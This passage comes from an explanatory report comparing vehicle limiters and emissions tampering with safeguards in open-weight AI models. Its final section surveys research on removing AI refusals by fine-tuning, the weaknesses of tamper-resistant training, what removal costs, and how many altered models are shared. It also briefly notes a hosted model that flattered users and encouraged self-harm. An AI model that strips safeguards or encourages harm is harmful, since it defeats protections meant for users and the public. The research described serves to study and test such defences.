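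European researchers have had police inspect some of the trucks whose exhaust tested dirty. In plume chasing, a car with gas analysers follows a truck, samples its exhaust and usually classifies the truck in less than a minute. *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing* (Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,969 trucks measured in six countries between 2016 and 2023. For the newest class of truck, whose laboratory limit is 460 milligrams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, it classes readings above 1,200 as suspicious and those above 2,200 as high.

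In 2023, 41% of trucks in Czechia, 34% in Slovakia and 8% in Germany were suspicious or high emitters. Germany's share had fallen from 28% in 2019, though part of that fall must come from newer trucks built to tighter rules. Denmark, which inspects trucks strictly, had 16% in 2020.

The authorities inspected 141 of the suspicious and high emitters. In the 2022 Czech campaign, they found tampering in 38% of the high emitters and none of the suspicious ones. In Denmark the figures were 27% and 10%. If the Czech proportions still held in 2023, proven tampering would account for at most 16% of all trucks measured in the Czech Republic that year (38% of 41% is about 16%). The other flagged trucks had defects, software faults or a cause the inspectors missed.

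Inspectors could easily miss tampering. Finding a hidden device sometimes meant dismantling much of the truck, and owners often tampered because a part had already broken, so the same truck could have both a broken part and a hidden device. In Belgium, inspectors blamed most of the high readings on catalysts that had not warmed up. Schmidt and colleagues thought this was unlikely after a long motorway drive, and noted that tampering can look like a cold catalyst.

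Drivers also seem to have adapted to the checks. Near fixed inspection points, the researchers saw fewer trucks and a smaller share of high emitters. They suspected that drivers warned one another, then took another route or switched the controls back on. In Czechia, where police inspected trucks by day, 39% of trucks were suspicious or high emitters during the day and 70% at night. Night traffic may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to make deliberate avoidance plausible.

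### Counting particles at periodic inspections

For years, periodic inspections in Europe could not detect a missing particulate filter. The Brussels Times reports that journalists from the Belgian broadcaster VRT removed the filter from their own car, and the car then passed inspection.

DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to inspection rules, explains that the older test measures how much light the smoke blocks, and modern engines make so little visible smoke that many pass without a filter. Lowering the limit would not help, because the instruments have an error of nearly half the limit. Inspectors may read fault codes from the car's computer instead, but people who remove filters often alter the computer too. When they do, the check fails in the same way as reading the stored speed on a truck with false tyre entries.

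The newer test counts particles with a probe that the inspector puts into the exhaust pipe while the engine idles. *Partikelanzahl-Messung bei Dieselfahrzeugen*, from the Swiss environment office (BAFU), reports that a 14-year-old bus with a retrofitted filter can emit fewer than 1,000 particles per cubic centimetre, while a three-year-old bus whose factory filter has failed can emit more than a million. The gap is so wide that a cheap instrument with an error of 25% is accurate enough. Germany and Switzerland set the limit at 250,000, and Belgium and the Netherlands at a million.

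DieselNet's *PN-PTI testing starts in more European countries* (2023) reports that Belgium introduced the test in July 2022 and the Netherlands and Switzerland in January 2023. In early Flemish results and Dutch pilot data, about 10% of ten-year-old cars failed, and the failure rate rose sharply among older cars. Germany introduced the test later in 2023. In its first results, 32,285 of 940,809 vehicles (3.4%) failed at the first attempt, according to the trade magazine autoservicepraxis (2024). The German test covers only vehicles in the newest emissions class, which helps explain the lower rate.

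Neither figure is a tampering rate. Filters wear out, and the German failure rate rose with mileage, which is consistent with wear. But owners know when their inspection is due, so some will have fitted a new filter beforehand, and a few may have borrowed one. In those cases, the test would have led owners to restore the limit, at least temporarily, without recording a failure.

According to DieselNet, the Dutch government also let owners of older cars and vans declare a broken or missing filter and pay a surcharge on their annual tax instead of replacing it. This spared poorer owners a bill that might exceed the car's value, but it also let owners pay to opt out of a mandated limit.

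The particle test does not detect tampering with NOx controls, so a truck can pass it with its exhaust-fluid system switched off. No quick test at idle exists for NOx. The fluid system works only when hot, and experiments showed that a car needs 10 to 15 minutes of driving before a NOx reading is informative.

### When the manufacturer cheats

All these checks rely on the vehicle having been clean when it left the factory, but Volkswagen's diesel cars were not. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on American roads. The Volkswagens met the NOx limit in the laboratory but exceeded it by 5 to 35 times on the road. After the results came out in May 2014, regulators questioned the company for more than a year, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had installed a defeat device.

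Volkswagen's software could detect the official emissions test because the test was predictable. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the emissions controls worked fully. At other times the software reduced their effect, so repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the problem.

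The software could not recognise roadside instruments, so it could not distort their readings in this way. *Post-Dieselgate*, by Grange, Farren and colleagues, examined the affected engines using 23,000 British roadside readings of diesel vehicles taken between 2012 and 2018. It found evidence that NOx emissions fell after the scandal.

American manufacturers may legally use software that reduces emissions controls in certain conditions if it protects the engine, they disclose it and the authorities approve. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a record civil penalty of $1.675 billion over cheating on emissions tests with engines for Ram pickups.

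Roadside data can help show whether owners or manufacturers are responsible for high emissions. If owners are tampering, a minority of trucks should be extremely dirty, whatever the make, and the rest fairly clean, as in Alberta. If a manufacturer's design is at fault, one model should have high average emissions from the start. *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (Meyer and Bernard, 2024) found the second pattern in over 360,000 readings from Colorado and Virginia. Ford's F-250 and F-350 pickups of model years 2016 to 2019 emitted far more than three rival models in the first year of measurement. The Ford pickups certified under the newer light-duty standard emitted three to four times the top of the permitted range.

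Meyer and Bernard called for further investigation but did not accuse Ford of using a defeat device. Their data also suggest an innocent explanation, which is that engineers may simply have designed the trucks to meet the tests that applied. Ford had certified these trucks under interim rules that exempted them from some supplementary tests. When the company had to pass those tests in 2020, emissions from its new trucks fell to about the level of its rivals'.

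Volkswagen had sold nearly 590,000 of the affected cars in the United States, about as many as the altered pickups in the EPA's study. Miles Keogh, who then led an association of state and local air regulators, told The Day that the pickups' excess emissions were 10 to 40 times greater than the cars'. Regulators could order Volkswagen to repair its cars or buy them back, but for the pickups they would have to find half a million owners, most of whom had paid to have the controls removed.

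## Limits that were repealed or stopped being enforced

Owners don't need to tamper with a limit if they can persuade the government to repeal it or stop enforcing it. Repeal is the easiest way for an individual owner to get rid of a limit, because one campaign lifts it for every machine at once and nobody risks a fine.

### The seat-belt interlock

Few American drivers wore seat belts in the early 1970s. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wanted cars to protect people automatically, for example with airbags. In the meantime it let carmakers fit an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. Nearly all carmakers chose the interlock, and it became standard on cars built from 15 August 1973.

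Sensors in the front seats detected weight, and switches detected whether the belts were fastened. People had to sit down before buckling up, so leaving a belt permanently fastened did not work. But the sensors could not distinguish a passenger from a dog or a heavy bag of shopping, so either could keep the car from starting.

Drivers complained to Congress, and many disconnected the interlock. But observers found that somewhat more than half of drivers in interlock cars wore belts, about twice the share in the previous year's models. The others had bypassed the interlock or unbuckled after starting the engine.

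President Ford signed Congress's repeal of the seat belt interlock requirement on 27 October 1974, a little over 14 months after the requirement began. The new law barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The ban on requiring interlocks is still in force.

### A limiter that protects another control

The American diesel rules contain a similar device. A truck pulls just as well with an empty exhaust-fluid tank, so an owner could save money by not filling it. Eight environmental groups estimate that a gallon of fluid costs $3.50 and treats about 50 gallons of diesel (NRDC, *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027*, 2026). At that rate, a truck that burns 15,000 gallons of diesel a year would use about $1,050 worth of fluid.

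To remove this temptation, manufacturers program the engine to lose power when the fluid runs out. Sensors monitor the tank and the catalyst, and a warning lamp comes on when they detect a problem. If the driver does nothing, the engine computer cuts the truck's speed to five miles per hour within four hours, according to EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Guidance* (2025). The power cut is itself a capability limit, meant to keep the emissions control working.

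Diluting the fluid with water would also save money, so most manufacturers fit a sensor that measures the fluid's quality. EPA's *DEF Quality Monitoring Using Alternate Sensor Technologies* (2026), a letter to manufacturers, calculates that the operator of an excavator with a two-gallon fluid tank would save 90 cents per tank by diluting the fluid as far as possible without detection. A slight mistake would trigger a cut in engine power, so the agency thought few operators would try. Without that cut, the same operator could fill the tank with water and save $6.

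### When the sensor is wrong

The power cut also stops trucks whose owners have done nothing wrong. According to the EPA letter, the manufacturers' association said quality sensors had among the highest failure rates of any part in the system. The agency's early look at warranty data suggested that they caused a significant share of power cuts. The letter gives no failure rate, but in 2021 a sensor error affected all brands and led to an industry-wide recall.

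Land Line, the magazine of the truckers' association OOIDA, reports that trucks lost power even when their owners complied with the rules. Clean Trucking's *EPA strikes DEF sensor requirement, seeks to end derates over fluid quality* reports that fleets could not get replacement sensors during global parts shortages, and working trucks stood idle for weeks. A truck that drops to five miles per hour far from a workshop also needs a tow and is a hazard to other traffic.

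Complaints from honest owners do not show that the power cut is unnecessary, though, because the more owners it deters, the larger the share of stopped trucks that belong to honest owners. Suppose 100 owners in a fleet would like to run without fluid, and faulty sensors stop 50 compliant trucks a year. If the power cut deters none of the 100, it stops 150 trucks, and a third of them belong to honest owners. If it deters 90, it stops 60 trucks, and five in six belong to honest owners. If it deters all 100, it stops only the 50 compliant trucks, so it can seem to do nothing but punish honest owners even though it is working.

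As one remedy, the EPA told manufacturers in March 2026 that they could drop the fluid-quality sensor and measure the NOx in the exhaust instead. This is an outcome check built into the truck, and Land Line reports that it tends to cause fewer false power cuts. But it works only when the system is spraying fluid, which typically requires exhaust at 190 °C or more, and it misses some diluted fluid. Only one manufacturer had kept using this method for certification, because the quality sensor detects dilution more quickly.

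### From a softer power cut to none

The EPA had responded to complaints before the current administration. In 2022 it adopted a gentler schedule for trucks from model year 2027, as EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* explains. The agency cannot legally order changes to vehicles already in use, so in August 2025 it published voluntary guidance urging manufacturers to rewrite the software for these vehicles.

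| Vehicle | Final stage before the guidance | First loss of power under the guidance | Final stage under the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 5 mph after 4 hours | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours | 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
| Coaches | 5 mph after 4 hours | 10% less torque after 3,000 miles or 40 hours | 50 mph after 10,500 miles or 200 hours |
| Heavy pickups and diesel cars | 5 mph after 4 hours | None before the final stage | 45 mph after 4,200 miles or 80 hours |
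| Tractors and other off-road machines | Idling only after 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours | 50% less torque after 100 hours |

American truckers may drive at most 11 hours a day, so 160 hours gives them at least two weeks to find a workshop. The softer schedule still keeps most of its deterrent effect on owners who never intend to buy fluid, because a haulier could not run a business at 25 mph. By July 2026, manufacturers had made new software available for over a million engines (EPA, 2026). Daimler alone had updated about 330,000 trucks between February and June, according to CDLLife's *Daimler updates software on 330,000 trucks to end 5 MPH DEF* (2026).

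Three weeks after Daimler announced that figure, the EPA proposed to abolish the power cuts. The proposal, published on 14 July 2026, would require new trucks and off-road machines to warn the operator with lights and sounds instead. Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a continuous visible signal and scheduled 90-second audible signals. Manufacturers could keep the current power cuts through model year 2028, and could still reduce power after that to protect the engine hardware. The EPA also asked whether it should let manufacturers remove the power cuts from vehicles already on the road.

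On 16 November, the EPA was still reviewing its proposed changes to the 2027 NOx rule (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

### The end of criminal cases

The federal ban on vehicle tampering is still law, but the government has stopped seeking the strongest penalties for breaking it. In January 2026 the EPA and the Justice Department each adopted a policy of no longer pursuing criminal tampering cases, according to Van Ness Feldman. A presidential memorandum of 29 June then told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicle to its original configuration. That wording fits a botched repair better than the complete removal of emissions controls, which takes a vehicle further from its original configuration.

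On 3 July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of tampering offences, describing their crimes as "fixing their car". *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the cases ranged from a logistics operator who had tampered with at least 13 of the company's own trucks to a seller connected with more than 250,000 defeat devices. Another had sold over 14,000 devices and continued after an EPA warning in 2015. Trump had earlier pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic.

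Some of the convicted mechanics say they did not know the work was illegal. Many others say they were helping customers who could not afford to repair their emissions controls. That may well be true of some customers, but one of the pardoned men charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable the monitoring software remotely, according to *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026).

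One seller sold 250,000 devices, and the EPA estimated that about 557,000 pickups had been altered. The two figures cover different vehicles and years, but they suggest that a few large sellers account for much of the trade. Prosecuting those sellers could therefore prevent many alterations, and easing enforcement against them could allow many more.

Will Humble, who directs the Arizona Public Health Association, told Reichley that the retreat was discretionary and had not changed the regulations. He expected no long-term harm unless the next president took a similar approach. That seems too optimistic. A future administration can resume prosecutions quickly, but a truck that loses its catalyst in 2026 may stay on the road without one for ten or fifteen years.

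### Pollution and repair

Truckers' groups welcomed the July proposal, and environmental groups denounced it (Domonoske, 2026, *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*). The EPA justifies the proposal on grounds of reliability, safety and cost. EPA (2026) announced savings of $12 billion for truckers, but the estimate comes mainly from shorter emissions warranties, which are also in the proposal. Van Ness Feldman notes that the agency conceded that higher operating costs would offset much of the saving. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what the power cuts cost truckers.

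The EPA also says in its *Proposed Rule* (2026) that the changes would retain almost 90% of the NOx reductions it had projected for the 2023 rule. The eight environmental groups object that the EPA did not try to estimate how much pollution removing the power cuts would cause. They calculated it themselves, assuming different shares of heavy vehicles would run without fluid. If 2% did, total NOx emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 21 to 38%, and between 16,200 and 37,300 people would die early. If 20% did, emissions would rise by 211 to 372%.

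These percentages imply that one truck without fluid adds as much NOx as 10 to 19 average trucks. The EPA's pickup study implied an average of about 17 for a truck without controls, so the groups' arithmetic is reasonable. It is not known how many owners would stop buying fluid. Owners who want to avoid it now have to pay someone to alter the truck, and many have. Without a power cut, leaving the tank empty would cost nothing at first, so 2% does not look extreme. But the president of the manufacturers' association testified that running entirely without fluid could cause catastrophic equipment failures. That risk should deter many owners, which makes 20% much harder to believe.

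The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, argues in *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that warnings alone would make compliance effectively voluntary. A coalition of states and cities also opposes the change in comments published by the California Attorney General (2026). States have authority over vehicles already in use, and Van Ness Feldman expects their inspection programmes to make drivers fix whatever sets off the new warnings. Drivers in states without inspections could ignore the warnings.

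The dispute over repair rights is about who has access to the tools and software needed for repairs. A farmer with a false sensor fault may need the manufacturer's software to clear it, and a dealer may be hours away at harvest time. In February 2026 the EPA told manufacturers that they could not cite the Clean Air Act as a reason to withhold repair tools or software for off-road machines. Guidance in July extended the principle to all vehicles. Manufacturers must offer owners, on reasonable terms, the same service and repair information that they give their branded service centres, but they can withhold proprietary software code.

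Separating diagnosis from reprogramming makes sense in principle, since an owner needs to diagnose a fault but rarely needs to rewrite the engine program. In practice, some tools may do both. Repair access also removes one of the better excuses for tampering, because an owner who can replace a failed sensor cheaply has less reason to pay for a full delete. Longer warranties have the same effect, and earlier administrations extended them partly for that reason. The July proposal would cancel that extension, which would work against the agency's own repair policy. Hughes (2026), in *Trump Claims 'Right To Repair' Victory*, argues that the June memorandum was less about repair than about weakening how California's air regulator certifies replacement parts.

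### Truck limiters that governments dropped

In 2016 two American agencies proposed requiring speed limiters on new trucks and buses above 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes), and asked for comments on a top speed of 60, 65 or 68 miles per hour. The American Trucking Associations, which represents many large fleets, had petitioned for a limiter rule in 2006. OOIDA, whose members include many owner-drivers, fought the mandate. The government withdrew the unfinished proposal in July 2025, almost nine years later.

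The Indian state of Karnataka went a step further and cancelled a speed-limiter requirement after protests against it.

The European Union is narrowing its speed limiter rule for a different reason. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would exempt electric vans weighing between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes fully loaded from the rule. A heavy battery pushes such a van over the 3.5-tonne threshold, so it needs a limiter set to 90 km/h, while a diesel van that carries the same load does not. The Commission argued that the requirement adds costs, puts off small businesses and makes it harder for manufacturers to meet their carbon dioxide targets.

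On safety, the Commission pointed out that modern vans have driver assistance that did not exist in 2002, when the rule first covered vehicles of this size, including systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit. These systems are weaker than a limiter because a driver can override them. The Commission could also have treated electric and diesel vans equally by requiring limiters on the diesel ones, but it chose to remove the limit from the electric ones. As a result, the vans that hauliers may already have been buying to avoid the limiter would become available in a heavier, electric version.

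### The Ontario law that survived

Ontario's limiter law also faced a serious challenge in court. Officers charged a trucker, Gene Michaud, whose limiter was set to about 109 km/h instead of 105. Michaud, with OOIDA's support, argued that the limiter endangered drivers because they sometimes need to speed up to avoid danger. In 2012 a justice of the peace ruled that the law violated the right to security of the person under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and acquitted him.

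Higher courts reversed that decision. In 2015 the Court of Appeal for Ontario accepted that the limiter could occasionally put a driver in danger and that the law therefore infringed the right. The court upheld the law anyway, because the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights and the court judged that the benefit to public safety justified this one. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal. Speeds the province measured around that time suggest that most truck limiters were working.

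### Why some limits fell

| Limit | Who bore the cost | Trouble for people who complied | Who fought it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US seat-belt interlock | People in the front seats, on every trip | Frequent | Drivers, without much organisation | Repealed after 14 months |
| US exhaust-fluid power cuts | Truckers and farmers | Enough for a recall; no published rate | Trucking groups and farmers | Softened in 2025; abolition proposed in 2026 |
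| US truck speed limiter | Mainly owner-drivers | None, as it never took effect | OOIDA, against large fleets | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU limiter on heavier electric vans | Van makers and small firms | Extra cost, with no known pattern of failures | The Commission, to help electric vans | Exemption proposed in 2025 |
| Ontario truck speed limiter | Mainly owner-drivers | Rarely, a driver unable to speed up in danger | OOIDA, against large fleets | Upheld |

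The interlock and the power cut are the most alike, because each could immobilise a machine whose user had done nothing wrong, and each gave legislators or officials a simple story to repeat. Ontario's truck limiter almost never restricted blameless drivers, because those who obeyed the speed limit seldom reached it.

The American truck proposal failed before any truck had the limiter it would have required, so false alarms cannot explain its failure. The industry was split in much the same way in Ontario and the United States, with large fleets in favour and owner-drivers against. But the American opponents only needed the government to abandon a plan, which is much easier than persuading judges to overturn a law in force, as Ontario's opponents had to do.

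Organisation helps because somebody has to pay for a campaign before everyone can benefit, just as somebody has to pay for the first break of a software limit. Owners who contribute nothing benefit too, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. An association such as OOIDA gets round this by collecting dues. The interlock's opponents hardly needed an association, because millions of drivers had the same daily complaint and could write to Congress for the price of postage.

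These cases are not enough to estimate how often mandated limits are repealed. They are well known because somebody attacked the limit, and in most cases because the attack succeeded. Limits that nobody fights, such as the European truck limiter for most of the time since 1992, rarely lead to a court case or a presidential pardon. A fair estimate would need a list of all mandated limits from some starting date, including the uncontested ones, and a record of what happened to each.

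Fixing a limiter's faults may not always keep it in force. The EPA proposed to abolish the power cuts after it had approved a sensor less prone to false alarms and after manufacturers had begun giving truckers weeks instead of hours to make repairs.

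## Laboratory tests of limits built into AI models

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight AI model can remove its limits at home, whereas truck owners had to pay a tuning company or persuade a government to get rid of a limiter. Researchers have spent several years trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, and others have tested the results. These tests are better controlled than roadside checks of trucks because the testers know exactly which model they altered and how. But they cover only a few dozen models, most of them small and all of them built for text.

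### Who holds the key to an AI model

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has a model's weights. Trained refusals take more work to remove, but enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

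The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights and therefore control of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies people already have would still work. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too, but the provider can at least inspect the training examples.

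Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. Each step runs a small batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts its weights. According to Casper and colleagues, safeguards produced by the leading safety training methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps.

### A safeguard trained against tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR that was meant to last much longer. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and trained it to lose its specialist knowledge of a dangerous field. Then they simulated tampering over and over. The computer fine-tuned the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back, measured how far this had worked, and adjusted the original weights so that the next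 attempt would work less well. In simplified form, the training made this sum as small as possible:

4T + R

T measures how well the simulated tampering works, and R measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities. Without R, training could succeed by ruining the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Answering them requires expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25% right. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge in 28 different ways, mostly with 1,000 training steps and sometimes with 5,000.

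| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| With TAR, before tampering | 24.0 | 29.2 | 26.3 |
| With TAR, after tampering (average) | 31.3 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| With the best other method, after tampering (average) | 57.2 | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, with TAR | 54.9 | 57.9 | 55.8 |

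On average, tampering with TAR restored very little of the ability it had removed, and the other safeguards did far worse. The worst case matters more than the average, though, because someone who wants the limit gone will use whichever attempt works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was not robust to two of the 28 attempts, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation. TAR also made the model considerably less capable in general. In the biology version, the general knowledge score fell from 67.3% to 54.9%, a loss of 29% of the model's margin over guessing.

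TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, an ordinary Llama model complied with 72.5% of harmful test requests, and a Llama model with TAR complied with 63.9%.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the safeguard held even after thousands of steps. The abstract of the version published at a conference in 2025 has "hundreds" instead.

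### Repeating the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues reran that test five times with the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples at random each time. At two of the training speeds, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the same model without RepNoise. Without the shuffling, they got the published result. So the developers had reported their result correctly, but it came from a single fixed order of examples, and a tamperer can try as many orders as they like. If each try had a one-in-five chance of working, at least one of five tries would work about two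 times in three.

TAR had the same weakness. Both safeguards could also become much less effective when Qi and colleagues ran the fine-tuning with a different program, changed its settings slightly, or changed the format of the test questions. Information that models had supposedly unlearned was often still in them and easy to recover.

Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may still make tampering harder, but they want developers to make narrower claims, as makers of household safes do. One safe rating certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. No developer of an AI safeguard can yet give a figure that outsiders would trust as much. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best independent result Casper and colleagues knew of was several hundred.

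### Why safety and usefulness belong in one test

Overwriting a model's weights with random numbers would make it perfectly safe but useless, and a test of safety alone would still give it the highest score. Careless fine-tuning can also produce a model that agrees to every harmful request but answers with nonsense, and a test that counts only refusals would wrongly class it as dangerous.

Because tampering can also damage a model's general abilities, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set a floor for usefulness in *TAMPERBENCH*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high scores to specific, convincing answers that complied with the request. Then they kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge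 test. Without this rule, the search for the most harmful version cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, which would make the model of little help to a criminal.

Even with the rule, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence, and TAR did best of these, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18% on the knowledge test before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. The rule compares each model with its own earlier score, so a tampered TAR model could pass with a very low score on the knowledge test, and its 0.76 probably overstates the danger.

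Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models, and none withstood the full range of tampering while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attempt, which used at most 64 steps of training on mostly harmless examples. Tuning a defence called Booster against that attempt cut the resulting harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

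That partial success could still matter, because owners can lose a safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, though by less. A business that adapts a model to its own work may weaken the refusals without noticing, much as a haulier who fits new tyres can make a speed limiter inaccurate.

Larger models were no safer than smaller ones in the few trials that Hossain and colleagues ran. After the same form of tampering, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 and one with 8 billion scored 0.83, where a higher score means a less safe model.

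Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, follow a model throughout the tampering instead of testing it only before and after. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps, each time calculating

score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of the expert biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average share of right answers on three general tests. Multiplying the two keeps a high score on one from making up for a collapse in the other. The final result combines scores from the whole run, so a safeguard that fails at step 400 ranks above one that fails at step 50.

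Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first with 0.358. The version of Llama with TAR came last with 0.145 (0.161 in the running text). Its safety score was 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144. The safety score means that it got about 8% of the biology questions right. A model that lacked the knowledge and guessed among the four options would get near 25%, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer. By the same formula, a model that guessed on every four-option question would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is higher than the TAR model's score.

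The rest of the ranking is less informative. Most of the eleven models never had any biology knowledge removed, so a high safety score may only mean that a model knew little biology to begin with. Each test also had only 100 questions, so small gaps are meaningless, such as 0.321 for a defended Llama versus 0.316 for an undefended one. The evidence against TAR is much stronger, because Hossain and colleagues found the same loss of ability with different questions.

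### Leaving the knowledge out

The safeguards described so far all try to suppress something the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove the relevant texts before training, so that the model never learns it. This is closer to fitting a vehicle with a smaller engine than to limiting a large one.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on data from which they had removed biology texts that could help somebody make a weapon. The models did poorly on questions about that subject but as well as models trained on unfiltered data on general tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the text of 2,000 long books. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

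The 10,000-step result is the best for any method described here, and far above the several hundred steps that independent testers have found for safeguards added after training. But the figures aren't quite comparable, because the 10,000 comes from the developers' own tests. Hossain and colleagues left filtered models out of their experiments. The review by Casper and colleagues, which cites one other project that reached thousands of steps, shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*.

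According to the review, however, filtering works best when developers remove an entire scientific or engineering field. It has not produced durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics or for simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. One attempt at filtering with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate skills that rely on mostly the same knowledge, such as attacking and defending computers.

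None of these experiments involved image models, so they provide little evidence about the EU's ban on nudification systems, even though one of the ban's recitals suggests cleaning the training data.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered model a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, it could answer questions about biological threats. Many people already use AI models in a similar way, since the models increasingly search the web before they answer. The provider of a hosted model could watch for such requests and block them, but nobody can do that for a model on a user's own computer. One kind of training stopped the filtered models from using supplied texts, but tampering could undo it.

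It is uncertain how much the workaround weakens the limit. Answering a question from a page that contains the answer is much easier than finding the right pages and combining them over weeks. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a field may have the same disadvantage as a beginner. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

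### What removal costs

Removing a model's ordinary refusals was cheap by 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates the work. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removal can take as little as a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough.

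Tamper-resistant training has done little to change this. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is less than Dutch companies charged to remove a van's speed limiter. The estimate covers only computing. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text on a specialist subject could be much harder than paying for computer time, though it is unclear how big an obstacle that is. Once somebody has removed the limits and uploaded the modified model, later users pay almost nothing.

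### Counting altered models

A laboratory test can establish whether removal is possible and what resources it takes, but not how many people do it. The available evidence on that consists of counts of models that people share publicly, mostly on Hugging Face.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used software that traced each model to the models and training data it came from. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also started with a word search, but then used an AI model to sort the results into original alterations, compressed copies and false hits.

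| Source | Data up to | Altered models found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Not given |
| NPR | 31 May 2026 | Over 6,000 of one type, against about 600 in 2024 | Not given |

The figure of 179 million downloads, which is the average per model multiplied by the number of models, greatly overstates tampering. Lin and colleagues looked for any model without safeguards, including those that never had them, which people can use to work around limits without tampering with a model. Five models that never had safeguards, among them Mistral-7B-v0.1 and several from the older GPT-Neo family, account for about 50 million of the downloads.

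Sokhansanj's count is more accurate, but the search words included "roleplay", which must have brought in some models whose safety limits nobody had altered. Most of the altered models probably behave as their names indicate. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The 20 came from different model families and were not a random sample.

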